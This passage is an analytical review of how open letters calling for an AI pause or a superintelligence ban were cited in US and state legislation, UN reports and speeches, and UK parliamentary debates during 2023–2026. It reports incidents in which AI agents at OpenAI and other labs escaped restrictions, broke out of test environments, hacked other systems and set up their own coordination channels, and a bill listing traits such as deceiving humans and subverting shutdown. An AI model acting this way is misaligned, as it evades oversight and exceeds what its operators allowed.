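Sanders and Casar announced the legislation on 3 September, but press reports disagree on whether Sanders introduced a bill that day. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* and MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that he had. The release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, calls it "forthcoming legislation", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* noted that the full text was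 not yet out. About six days later, Common Dreams quoted Sanders as saying he would "soon be introducing" it.

The sponsors released the bill's text on Wednesday 23 September. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, gives that as the date of introduction, but Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) says the sponsors "unveiled" a proposal that had no number yet. The bill is now numbered S. 5493, and a critical November article in Reason, *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), links to the government's copy of it as introduced in the Senate. It is safest to say that the sponsors announced the bill on 3 September and that Sanders introduced it on 23 September or shortly afterwards.

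The September announcement mostly uses the bill's actual title, "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act", but once uses "Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act", so a title search should include both. Casar sits in the House and so cannot cosponsor a Senate bill, though some reports call him a cosponsor. A House version would have its own number and count separately.

### The ban and the statement compared

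*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, gives the definitions the sponsors published on 3 September. Reporters described slightly different definitions on 23 September. The last column of the table relies on Stan, Roll Call, Reason and the Associated Press report in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

| | Superintelligence statement | Announcement, 3 September | Bill, as reported from 23 September |
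|---|---|---|---|
| Level of ability | greatly outperforms all humans | matches or exceeds human performance | exceeds human performance |
| Range of tasks | essentially all cognitive tasks | a broad range | most |
| Other systems banned | none | those able to disempower humanity, or with abilities such as subverting shutdown commands | those able to destroy or disempower humanity, or with any one "precursor" trait |
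| When the ban ends | broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in | never | never |
| Less capable systems | not covered | pause on advanced AI until a regulator has rules | pause on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new department has staff and rules |
| Penalties | none given | up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | up to 20 years in prison |
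| Other countries | not specified | the US seeks international agreements | the US seeks international agreements |

The definition of 3 September would have outlawed a system that merely equalled people across a broad range of tasks, which is closer to the usual meaning of artificial general intelligence than to superintelligence. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and the company's president said it might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios. The summary, read literally, could therefore have banned a product already on sale.

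Later descriptions of the bill omit the word "match", either because the sponsors raised the threshold or because reporters simplified the wording. Even the later threshold, which requires a system to beat human performance at most tasks, is much lower than the statement's, which requires it to beat every human by a wide margin at nearly all tasks. The phrase "human performance" also doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an ordinary person or the best expert in each field.

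The statement and the Sanders and Casar bill differ most in when the ban would end. The statement's signers set two conditions for lifting their prohibition, so Russell could say it was not a ban "in the usual sense". The bill is a ban in that sense, because it would stay in force until Congress changed the law, however good the evidence for lifting it. Sanders said in the announcement that the American people and people around the world "must determine that future", which resembles the idea of public buy-in, but the reported provisions contain no test of public support.

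The bill's temporary pause is closer to the pause letter, since both apply only to the most advanced AI systems. The letter defines those systems by comparison with GPT-4, while the bill uses the amount of computation in training, which is easier to measure and doesn't depend on a company's product. The letter asked for a pause of at least six months, but the bill sets no period, so the pause would last longer if the department was slow to hire staff or write rules. After the pause, companies would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI, would have to submit plans before starting development, and would need final approval before releasing a system to the public.

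### Systems that might lead to superintelligence

The precursor clause has no counterpart in either text. Reason reports that the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. These include the abilities to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, break into computers, deceive humans, modify the system's own functions, and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one precursor.

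Reason objects that the bill would outlaw existing AI. When the sponsors released it, they said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, both of which are traits the bill lists. Reason adds that the criminal penalties cover recklessness as well as intent, and that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement (AI repeatedly building better AI) without defining it.

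The objection seems right about the most advanced models, if the clause works as Reason describes it. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. The objection and his statement can both be true, since most AI has none of these traits. But the bill would apply at once to systems that companies already run, whereas the superintelligence statement's signers asked for a prohibition on something that nobody had built.

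A supporter could reply that a ban on superintelligence alone would come too late, because developers might not recognise a superintelligent system until they had made one. Russell raised nearly the same problem in his 2023 testimony, and the precursor clause is a guess at how to solve it. According to the September summary, a new federal agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a developer might sometimes be able to repair a system instead of destroying it.

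By November Casar wanted a narrower bill. He posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and said on a podcast that a "skinny bill" on the subject should be a priority in the next Congress and might attract Republicans. This moved his position further from the superintelligence statement, which does not cover how a superintelligence might come about.

The word "superintelligence" in a bill is not by itself evidence that the sponsor had read the Future of Life Institute's statement. Josh Hawley introduced S. 2938 in the U.S. Senate in late September 2025, about three weeks before the institute published its statement. The bill proposed a federal testing programme that would assess whether AI systems could reach artificial superintelligence. The programme's staff would develop options for preventing or managing that, including nationalisation.

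### The reasons the sponsors gave

Sanders and Casar had stronger evidence to cite in September than Sanders had in March. They begin their case in the 3 September release with acknowledgements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the previous weeks that their AI had hacked into other companies' systems. They give the most space to a July incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents reached the internet on their own, sent one another tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The release quotes some of the messages, including "We should obey collective".

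The sponsors also present new viruses, which Stanford University scientists created with AI, as a sign that someone could use AI to make biological weapons. Sanders's August letter had used the same research. The Examiner describes the experiment more narrowly, reporting that the viruses infected bacterial cells.

Sanders and Casar also invoke the companies' own promises, saying that their bill "holds these frontier labs to their words". Meta and OpenAI had said in 2025 that they would stop development if their technology outran their ability to operate it safely, and Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. A company's promise is more useful for this purpose than an open letter. Altman can't easily disown OpenAI's policy, whereas he can reject the pause letter without contradicting himself because he never agreed to it.

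After the announcement, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sanders gave that as the reason for his bill, and Casar called for hearings. Fortune reports that the sponsors also gathered endorsements from employees of AI companies. The endorsers included Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. These endorsements serve much the same purpose as signatures on an open letter, with the advantage of supporting this particular bill.

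Sanders's office quoted the pause letter in its March press release but cited none of the four statements in its release of 3 September. When he presented the final text, Sanders said that scientists "have been clear" that AI is an existential threat, which could refer to the extinction statement, the superintelligence statement or no text in particular. The count excludes the bill itself, S. 5493, which may contain a citation. If the bill has a findings clause like the one in the data centre bill, a citation would most likely be there.

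Opponents have argued against the policy and have not mentioned the statements either. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, replied that AI's benefits are already tangible while many of its worst risks remain speculative, and that China would not stop because the United States did. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants tighter controls, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach". Fortune considers the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

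### State laws and a request for pacing

State legislatures have passed more laws on advanced AI than Congress has, but it is unclear whether any of those laws cites the statements. The first papers to check are those for four bills: California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024; California's SB 53, which became law in 2025; New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act; and Illinois's SB 315. The law firm Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), last updated on 3 August, lists the RAISE Act and SB 315 as enacted.

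The states differ in where a citation would appear. California legislators often put findings in the bill, so the legislature votes on them. In New York, the sponsor normally gives the reasons in a separate memorandum, which a search of bill texts would miss. California committee staff also write an analysis of each bill that lists its supporters and opponents. The Future of Life Institute's name may appear there only because the Institute supported the bill.

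The count also excludes state resolutions that ask for a pause or a ban. Steptoe's tracker covers only selected topics in five states, so it can't show whether any such resolutions exist. A search for "moratorium" would mostly return measures on data centres. Sanders's office said in March that more than 100 communities had passed data-centre moratoriums and that 12 states were considering statewide ones.

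The legislators who wrote the state laws have made one request that closely resembles the pause letter's. In September 2026, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, with two other state legislators, wrote to the leading AI companies. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Sen. Wiener's office, says they asked for an agreement to pace the development of increasingly powerful models until safety research catches up. The companies would negotiate the agreement together, and independent third parties would verify it. The legislators call it a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework and say it would not replace legislation.

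Like the pause letter's signers, they address the laboratories first, want all the leading ones to take part and insist on verification. But they ask for a slowdown instead of a halt, and set no period or threshold. Like Sanders, they cite as evidence the July attack by OpenAI's agents. They also cite OpenAI's announcement that its new model had reached the company's "critical" level of cybersecurity capability. The release cites none of the four statements, although Wiener had signed the Red Lines call a year earlier.

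A search for "pause" could easily miss the request because the legislators used the word "pacing". António Guterres also used it at the United Nations that month.

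## United Nations and other intergovernmental documents

UNESCO issued a press release about AI on 30 March 2023, a day after the pause letter reached the newspapers. According to Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Calls on Governments to Implement Global Ethical Framework on Artificial Intelligence*, the agency mentioned that over 1,000 tech workers had called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. It then asked governments to immediately and fully implement the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO's 193 member states had adopted in November 2021.

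This counts as a citation because UNESCO gave the letter's date, number of signers and request, which are enough to identify it without the title or sponsor. The term "tech workers" is loose, since the signers included academics such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. CGTN (2023), reporting the next day, also mentions Elon Musk and ChatGPT. Media Rights Agenda mentions neither, so CGTN may have added them, and UNESCO's own page is the safer source of wording for a published count.

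The citation is a clear case of symbolic use, because UNESCO's policy was already sixteen months old when the letter appeared. Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's director-general, said, "It is high time to implement the strategies and regulations at national level." She could have said this a month earlier, but the letter gave her an occasion when journalists would listen. The Future of Life Institute's claim that UNESCO had "leveraged" the letter therefore seems fair, although UNESCO used it to promote its own policy.

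Fox News reports that UNESCO's release described the 2021 Recommendation as providing all necessary safeguards. If so, governments only had to carry out what they had already agreed to, and laboratories did not have to stop training AI systems. UNESCO was in effect offering an alternative to the pause, though Media Rights Agenda quotes no opinion from the agency on the pause.

UNESCO listed concerns about discrimination, stereotyping, gender inequality, disinformation, privacy, data protection, and human and environmental rights. The signers shared the concern about disinformation but also feared losing control of AI, which UNESCO did not list.

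UNESCO and the letter's signers partly agreed on who should decide. UNESCO wrote that industry self-regulation was "clearly not sufficient", and the signers wanted no decisions "delegated to unelected tech leaders", as Fortune quoted them. But the signers' main request began with a voluntary halt by the laboratories, which is a form of self-regulation. UNESCO's tools were also much slower than a six-month halt. Countries assess how ready they are to regulate AI, and they report on their progress every four years.

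UNESCO kept to this policy, announcing in a later release, *AI Ethics*, that eight technology companies had committed to apply the Recommendation. A British minister used the letter similarly, telling Parliament in April 2023 that it supported the government's existing plans.

### What the search covered

The December 2026 search for "pause", "moratorium", "open letter" and the names of the four statements found only one citation, in UNESCO's release, so the total for UN bodies is at least one.

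| Text | Part covered | Citations found |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO release, March 2023 | news reports of it | 1, of the pause letter |
| Security Council meeting on AI, July 2023 | none | no result |
| Advisory body's interim report, December 2023 | all, with annexes | 0 |
| Advisory body's final report, September 2024 | first 13 of about 100 pages | 0 in those pages |
| International AI Safety Reports | none | no result |
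| Scientific panel's preliminary report, July 2026 | body and first 103 references | 0 |
| Guterres, 1 and 6 July 2026 | full prepared texts | 0 |
| Guterres, 23 and 24 November 2026 | news reports | 0 in those reports |

The search's most important omission is probably the record of the Security Council meeting. A member of the House of Lords had already asked about seeking a pause through the Council, so that record is an obvious place to look. The search also left out the OECD, the G7 and the Council of Europe, all of which have produced texts on AI since the pause letter.

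### The advisory body's reports

Secretary-General António Guterres formed a High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, with nearly forty members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its interim report, published that December, cites none of the statements that existed by then (UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body, 2023).

The nearest passage begins "There is also concern about uncontrollable or uncontainable AI". The members add that such AI could pose an existential threat to humanity, and that people disagree about whether and how to assess such threats. The passage appeared seven months after the extinction statement, so it may allude to that statement, but the members do not say whose concern they mean.

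They come closest to considering a prohibition on some kind of AI when they discuss "red lines", nearly two years before the Red Lines call. Their main example is a machine that targets and harms people without human control. In a list of questions for later consultation, they ask what should trigger a red line, suggest the ban on human cloning as a possible model, and ask how anyone would enforce a red line.

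The members suggested that countries jointly maintain an emergency response capacity, including "off-switches", and estimated that setting it up might take 36 months, six times the minimum length of the pause proposed in the pause letter. They also worried about missing AI's benefits through "an excess of caution".

The members compared nine existing governance efforts, including the American executive order and the UK's AI Safety Summit, both only weeks old, so they didn't omit the letter for lack of interest in recent events. They also included two industry-backed groups, so they were willing to look beyond governments. But an open letter isn't a system for governing AI, so it would have been out of place in that comparison.

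*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) is the final report of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. Its first 13 pages do not cite any pause letter or superintelligence-ban statement, but the other 87 or so may. In the first 13 pages, the body recommends an independent scientific panel to assess AI and a regular policy dialogue among governments. The General Assembly provided for both in a 2025 resolution.

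### A signer as co-chair

The new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members. Its co-chairs are Bengio, who signed both the pause letter and the superintelligence statement, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The panel's preliminary report, released on 1 July 2026, cites none of the four statements in its body. The word "superintelligence" appears once, in a sentence about how the meaning of "AI" has changed.

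The search covered only the first 103 of at least 386 references in the panel's scientific assessment. It found no open letter calling for a pause, though one could still be cited among the rest. The 103 include a Reuters story, a consultancy's survey and the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the absence of an open letter probably has more to do with its content than its format. The panel could use a safety policy as evidence of what a company has promised to do, but a letter asking for a pause is mainly evidence that many people wanted one, which was not a question the panel was trying to answer.

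People associated with the statements appear in the references as researchers. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety co-wrote one entry, a survey of deception by AI systems, and Bengio appears several times. These entries do not count as citations of the statements because the panel is using only the research.

The same caution applies to Bengio's name at the front of the report. Members serve in a personal capacity, and they state in a disclaimer that the report does not represent the views of the United Nations. Bengio's position shows that Guterres and the member states were willing to have a signer in a prominent role, but not that they agreed with what he had signed. They may have chosen him for his scientific reputation alone.

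At the launch, an AFP reporter asked Bengio whether the panel should make recommendations, as many climate scientists now do. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, he answered that many scientists, including him and Ressa, take part in policy debates outside the UN. He thought recommendations from the panel itself would make its work "very politicized" and damage its ability to provide evidence. He gave a similar answer to an Al Jazeera reporter who asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine models before release.

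That rule partly explains the silence, but the panel did not follow it strictly. The members argue, for instance, that banning all access to generative AI for minors would conflict with beneficial uses in education and healthcare. They also write that rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting should ensure that societies "do not build and deploy systems with a potential for catastrophic harm". Taken literally, this goes further than the superintelligence statement, since a system could cause a catastrophe without being superintelligent. The members probably did not mean to propose a ban, but if they could write this, they could also have mentioned that thousands of people had asked for one.

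Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Reports, which are outside the count. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to an advisory panel, but the independent experts had full discretion over the content. A citation of a statement in one of these reports would therefore show that the experts thought it worth mentioning, not that 29 governments had endorsed it. The UN panel's references include the 2026 edition twice, apparently by mistake.

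### How agreement removes citations

At the July launch, Ressa said that when 40 scientists from different contexts have to agree, "you don't drift toward the most alarming claim", and the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The co-chairs could go further when they spoke for themselves, and UN News' *‘The science is here’* reports that Ressa considered the risks to societies, security and the human species already "too high".

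A citation of the pause letter would have been hard to negotiate. If a drafter of the 2023 interim report had proposed the sentence "More than a thousand experts have called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems," the other members would have had to settle whether the signers were experts, whether the report seemed to endorse them, and whether to mention their critics too. The members included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. The proposed pause would have stopped OpenAI's next large training run.

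The easiest way to reach consensus would be to drop the reference to the letter and keep the concern. The report would then contain something like "There is also concern about uncontrollable AI", and a reader could not tell whether the drafter had started from the letter or had never read it. In this way, consensus can reduce a citation to an allusion, or remove any trace of it that a search would find, though nothing suggests that this happened to the sentence in the interim report.

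Neither body required its members to endorse every point. The advisory body described its reports as a "majority consensus", and the scientific panel claimed a "broad consensus". A single objection would not necessarily have kept a citation out, but few members would want to spend their limited time defending the citation. Ressa said the scientific panel wrote its report in about a month and a half.

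Under these conditions, the absence of a citation is only weak evidence that the letter had no influence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a committee would cite the letter 10% of the time if the letter had influenced it and 2% of the time if it had not. Someone who initially put the chance of influence at 50% and then found no citation should lower it only to about 48%. The absence doesn't suggest hidden influence either.

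Getting a citation into a text that governments negotiate is harder still, because diplomats follow their governments' instructions, while members of an expert panel speak only for themselves. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres promoted the panel as a step towards "science-led governance", and the American delegation warned against centralised control of AI, according to The Star's *UN touts panel for 'human control' of AI at global summit* (2026). To quote the superintelligence statement with approval in a declaration, the other governments would have needed American consent or had to go ahead without the country where most of the leading laboratories are.

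UNESCO could cite the pause letter within a day because its press office did not have to ask 193 governments first.

### What Guterres asked for

A Secretary-General can mention a letter in a speech without a committee's agreement, although he has to keep the member states' confidence. His silence is therefore more informative than a panel's. If he would cite a statement 40% of the time when it had influenced him and 5% of the time when it had not, finding no citation would lower the estimated probability that it influenced him from 50% to about 39%.

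He cited none of the four statements in his prepared remarks at the launch of the panel's report (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). He told governments "Do not wait", meaning that they should agree on rules before AI advanced further.

The speech he gave in Geneva five days later, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is longer and contains more that a careless reader might count. Guterres, in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, set out four priorities:

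- safety, including common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to test them
- "red lines" on human rights, so that people and not machines make high-stakes decisions in justice, healthcare and policing
- money, skills and computing power for developing countries
- disclosure by AI companies of their systems' carbon, water and land footprint

None of the four is a pause or a ban on superintelligence. He used the phrase "red lines" but did not mention the Red Lines call, so the phrase is not a citation of it.

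Early in the speech he compared the spread of AI to an unplanned experiment on societies that had not given their consent. The comparison recalls the pause letter's title, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, and the word "consent" recalls the superintelligence statement's condition of strong public buy-in. The passage is at most an allusion, because critics have described many new technologies as experiments on the public.

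His proposals for children most resemble the superintelligence statement in form. Under the AI Child Safety Pledge, which he announced in Geneva, no company should deploy an AI system that children can access without child-specific safety testing and independent oversight. Both texts require proof of safety first, but the pledge concerns the release of ordinary products to children, not the development of superintelligence.

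Guterres traced his interest in AI to a 2017 speech in which he warned the General Assembly about its effects on jobs and global security. UN India's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* gives a timeline of AI regulation that begins with that speech and continues with the advisory body, the 2024 agreements, the scientific panel and the Geneva meeting. The timeline includes no open letters. An institution naturally tells its history through its own decisions, but the 2017 speech shows that Guterres's concern predates all four statements.

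On 23 November, at the close of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) adds that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

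Guterres spoke five weeks before the Red Lines call's deadline for an international agreement. His own deadline would fall in November 2027. He may have known of the call and thought its timetable hopeless, or he may not have had it in mind. The news reports of his remarks mention none of the statements, but the reports are short and may have omitted a passing reference.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said participants at the summit had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The summit's Call to Action was milder. According to Xinhua, it asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. More governments can support such investment than can support limits on the most advanced models.

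The next day Guterres repeated his request for common baselines and a risk framework to the Security Council, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. He also said that only humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. This matches one of the examples given by the Red Lines call's organisers, but the position was already common before the call, and Representative Ted Lieu had been promoting it in the US Congress.

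### Banning a weapon and banning superintelligence

Guterres said in Geneva that international law must ban one kind of AI, lethal autonomous weapons ("killer robots"), machines that select a target and take a life without human control and judgement. In November he asked the Security Council's members to urgently begin negotiating a binding instrument on these weapons.

This weapons ban and the superintelligence prohibition would cover different systems, overlapping only if someone armed a superintelligence. The weapons ban would cover a cheap drone that chose its own targets, even if it did everything else badly. A research system that greatly outperformed all humans would fall under the superintelligence prohibition whether or not it controlled a weapon.

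The UN advisory body was already calling autonomous targeting of people a red line in 2023, when states were considering such weapons under a treaty on conventional weapons. The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue cannot pursue the subject because the General Assembly limited both to non-military AI. In Geneva, Guterres acknowledged that the Dialogue was about civilian AI but still raised autonomous weapons.

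He was willing to demand a ban on autonomous weapons, so his milder language about frontier AI was probably deliberate. He may doubt that a ban on superintelligence is necessary, or he may think governments are unlikely to agree on one after discussing autonomous weapons for years without a treaty. A search for his name near the word "ban" would mostly find his statements about weapons.

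## Whether the citations changed any decision

No government in the records searched has adopted a pause in AI training or a ban on superintelligence. The statements could still have influenced smaller decisions, such as whether to propose a bill or seek an international agreement. The UK is the best place to look for this influence, because members of its Parliament have cited the statements often and its government became more worried about AI during 2026.

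### Four tests

A decision is good evidence of a statement's influence if it passes four tests:

1. It came after the statement.
2. It adopted something the statement asked for.
3. The people who made it credit the statement.
4. Other causes do not explain it as well.

Almost any recent AI policy passes the first test, since the pause letter is more than three years old. The test still rules out the plans that Paul Scully, the British minister, described in April 2023 as matching the letter, because officials had finished them before the letter became news.

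Passing the second test is weak evidence of influence unless the request is fairly unusual. A halt in training would be much stronger evidence than a rule on audits, because many regulators and companies wanted such a rule anyway.

Politicians may fail the third test for innocent reasons. They sometimes leave out the source that changed their minds because a newer one has a better argument, or credit a source that only added support for a decision they had already made.

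The fourth test is the hardest, because it requires guessing what would have happened without the statement. If ministers responding to a cyberattack would have made the same announcement anyway, the statement did not change their decision, even if they quoted it.

### Research on citation and use

Carol Weiss's 1979 paper on the uses of research gives two reasons not to treat citations as a measure of influence. Research often works by slowly changing what officials take for granted, which leaves few citations because officials may have forgotten where an idea came from by the time they act. Weiss also described a tactical use, in which an agency answers its critics by pointing out that research is under way. This can produce many citations of research whose findings hardly matter.

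Newson and colleagues' review of health policy studies found that, to measure influence, some researchers start with a piece of research and look for its effects, while others start with a policy and ask what shaped it. The second group tends to pay more attention to other causes. Counting citations of an open letter starts from the letter, so it tends to make the letter look important.

Databases such as Overton have made it much easier to count citations in official documents, but the counts don't show whether a citation changed a decision. Overton records the same match whether an official built a policy on a paper or added the paper to a finished draft. It also misses many references, so officials may have relied on a source that has no matches.

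For the UK, we can work backwards from what ministers did to the reasons they gave, but it helps to know first who was behind the citations.

### ControlAI and the Lords debates

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, began contacting British parliamentarians in December 2024, ten months before the superintelligence statement. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) reports that she had briefed more than 70 politicians as part of this work by mid-May 2025. About a third were MPs, a similar share were peers, and the rest were members of the devolved legislatures.

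*ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) says that the organisation's work "led to" the two Lords debates of January 2026. The speakers' words partly support this. On 8 January, Lord Fairfax thanked ControlAI for its support in preparing his speech (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In the same debate, Baroness Ritchie credited briefings from ControlAI's advisers for her understanding that nobody had a technical solution in sight. Lord Hunt and Baroness Foster thanked ControlAI on 29 January.

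In the two debates, five members cited the four statements seven times in total, and all five have some link to ControlAI. Fairfax, Ritchie and Foster thanked it in the speeches where they cited the statements. ControlAI lists Lord Clement-Jones as a supporter of its campaign, and Lord Goldsmith signed a letter that it published eight months later. The seven citations are therefore better evidence of one campaign's effort than of seven separate reactions to the statements.

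ControlAI also seems to have affected how members quoted the statements. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza, prints in full the text that ControlAI asks politicians to sign. According to its opening, Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads want the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, which is the first half of the extinction statement. Fairfax had read out the whole statement in 2023, but in January 2026 he quoted only that half, after a very similar list of people. He or his helpers probably took it from the campaign text.

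The campaign cannot have prompted Fairfax's initial concern, because he first cited the extinction statement seventeen months before ControlAI's outreach began. He also told the Lords in January that he had spoken about AI there in his twenties, after reading a book called *The Silicon Idol*.

By 5 May 2026 the campaign text had 125 signers, 93 at Westminster and 32 in devolved legislatures. According to lgonza, about half of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. Politicians who agree to a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the email, so this share does not quite measure persuasion. The assessment also comes from members of a community that works with ControlAI, as they disclose.

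Viscount Camrose, the minister who answered Fairfax in July 2023, joined ControlAI's list of supporters after losing office. He may have changed his mind, or he may just have been freer to say what he thought.

ControlAI had much less contact with ministers. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the science department, the figures were 314 and zero. The comparison is a little unfair because ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers, but they can only start a debate, and ministers decide how the government responds.

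### The minister's answer on 29 January

According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Lloyd answered Hunt's question about an international moratorium by saying that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI at the point of use. She said the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models and was sharing evidence of the most serious risks with the Home Office and other security bodies. She also said the UK's safety depended on being competitive, and described the ambition to lead in developing and deploying AI as "the way that will keep us safest of all."

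Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, dismissed the moratorium on the basis of the last point. It is a serious argument, since a country that builds no advanced AI has little say over how others build it. But it is a better argument against a halt by the UK alone, which Hunt had not asked for. A country with a strong AI industry could still propose a moratorium that bound everyone, and other governments might take its proposal more seriously.

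Her reply also closely matched what ministers had said before the debates. In a written answer of 3 December 2025, republished by Parallel Parliament, Kanishka Narayan wrote that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence but that the possibility "must be taken seriously". Lord Leong spoke of "considerable debate" on 8 January and again on 3 February. Leong and Lloyd both cited the 30 models and the same £15 million for research. Civil servants had evidently prepared a standard answer, and two debates in three weeks did not change it.

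On 16 July a minister told the Lords that the best way to regulate AI was still "context-specific regulation", according to Westminster Brief. She promised to legislate where the government saw a need.

### What Parliament did next

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill on 18 March 2026, with eleven MPs as co-sponsors. The amendment would let the government order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, a power that none of the four statements asks for. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, and its influence shows in the wording. The text describes superintelligent AI as systems that can compromise national security, escape human oversight and "upend international stability", as Andrea quotes it.

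Foster spoke of "upending international stability" on 29 January. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, later used the same phrase in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. None of the four statements contains it, so the most likely common source is ControlAI.

In a July Fortune article, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Ahmed (2026) reports that more than 125 lawmakers wanted the government to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, but it had not done so. Baroness Berger, who was leading the effort, told Ahmed that success would include formal recognition. The smaller change she could point to was that Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, had appointed an AI minister who would attend cabinet.

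Sobel went further on 8 September with a bill to prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reports that ControlAI drafted it. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* adds that the bill would create criminal offences and require the government to seek a global ban.

The bill shares its main aim with the superintelligence statement, but the drafters did not copy the statement's definition, which compares AI with human performance. The bill covers systems that could seriously damage national security through their ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" human authorities. This wording again describes a security threat, which is how ControlAI had been presenting the problem to parliamentarians.

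Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support the bill and to use the UK's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Parliament set the bill's second reading for 13 November, but bills of this kind rarely become law without government support.

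Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law, which lgonza uses as a comparison, is an example of stronger influence. The campaign started in May 2005, 412 MPs signed a motion in support, and the government announced a climate bill eighteen months after the campaign began. ControlAI's campaign was twenty-one months old when Sobel introduced a bill that the government opposed. ControlAI had the harder task, though, since most politicians in 2005 already accepted that climate change was real.

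### What the government did next

Narayan, by then a minister of state, made a written statement to Parliament on 7 September, the day before Sobel's bill. He warned that AI advancing faster than the techniques for controlling it "could pose a significant risk to public safety and national security". That is close to what Berger wanted, but *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) is about frontier AI in general and never uses the word "superintelligence" or refers to any of the four statements.

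Over the summer, AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own AI Security Institute had done things their operators did not intend. One had broken out of an isolated test environment, and hundreds had set up their own channels to coordinate. Narayan thought existing security practices and proper monitoring would almost certainly have prevented these incidents, so he favoured better security over a halt. He also listed the government's measures, including £115 million for work on biological risks and on responding to incidents caused by AI agents.

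Parliament may have influenced the date of his statement. Sobel had announced in July that a bill was coming, and the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Correspondence from Chair to Minister for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that its chair wrote to Narayan about AI safety on 4 September. But MPs usually return from their summer break in early September, and ministers often have a backlog of announcements then.

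Burnham made the biggest change on 30 November. He told a Commons committee that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out his plan for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", to keep humans in control of AI. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair.

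Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier, and he asked the AI Security Institute to publish a letter it had sent him. In the letter, two of the institute's directors warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (Self, 2026, *Burnham*). Burnham also confirmed that AI tools had enabled a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

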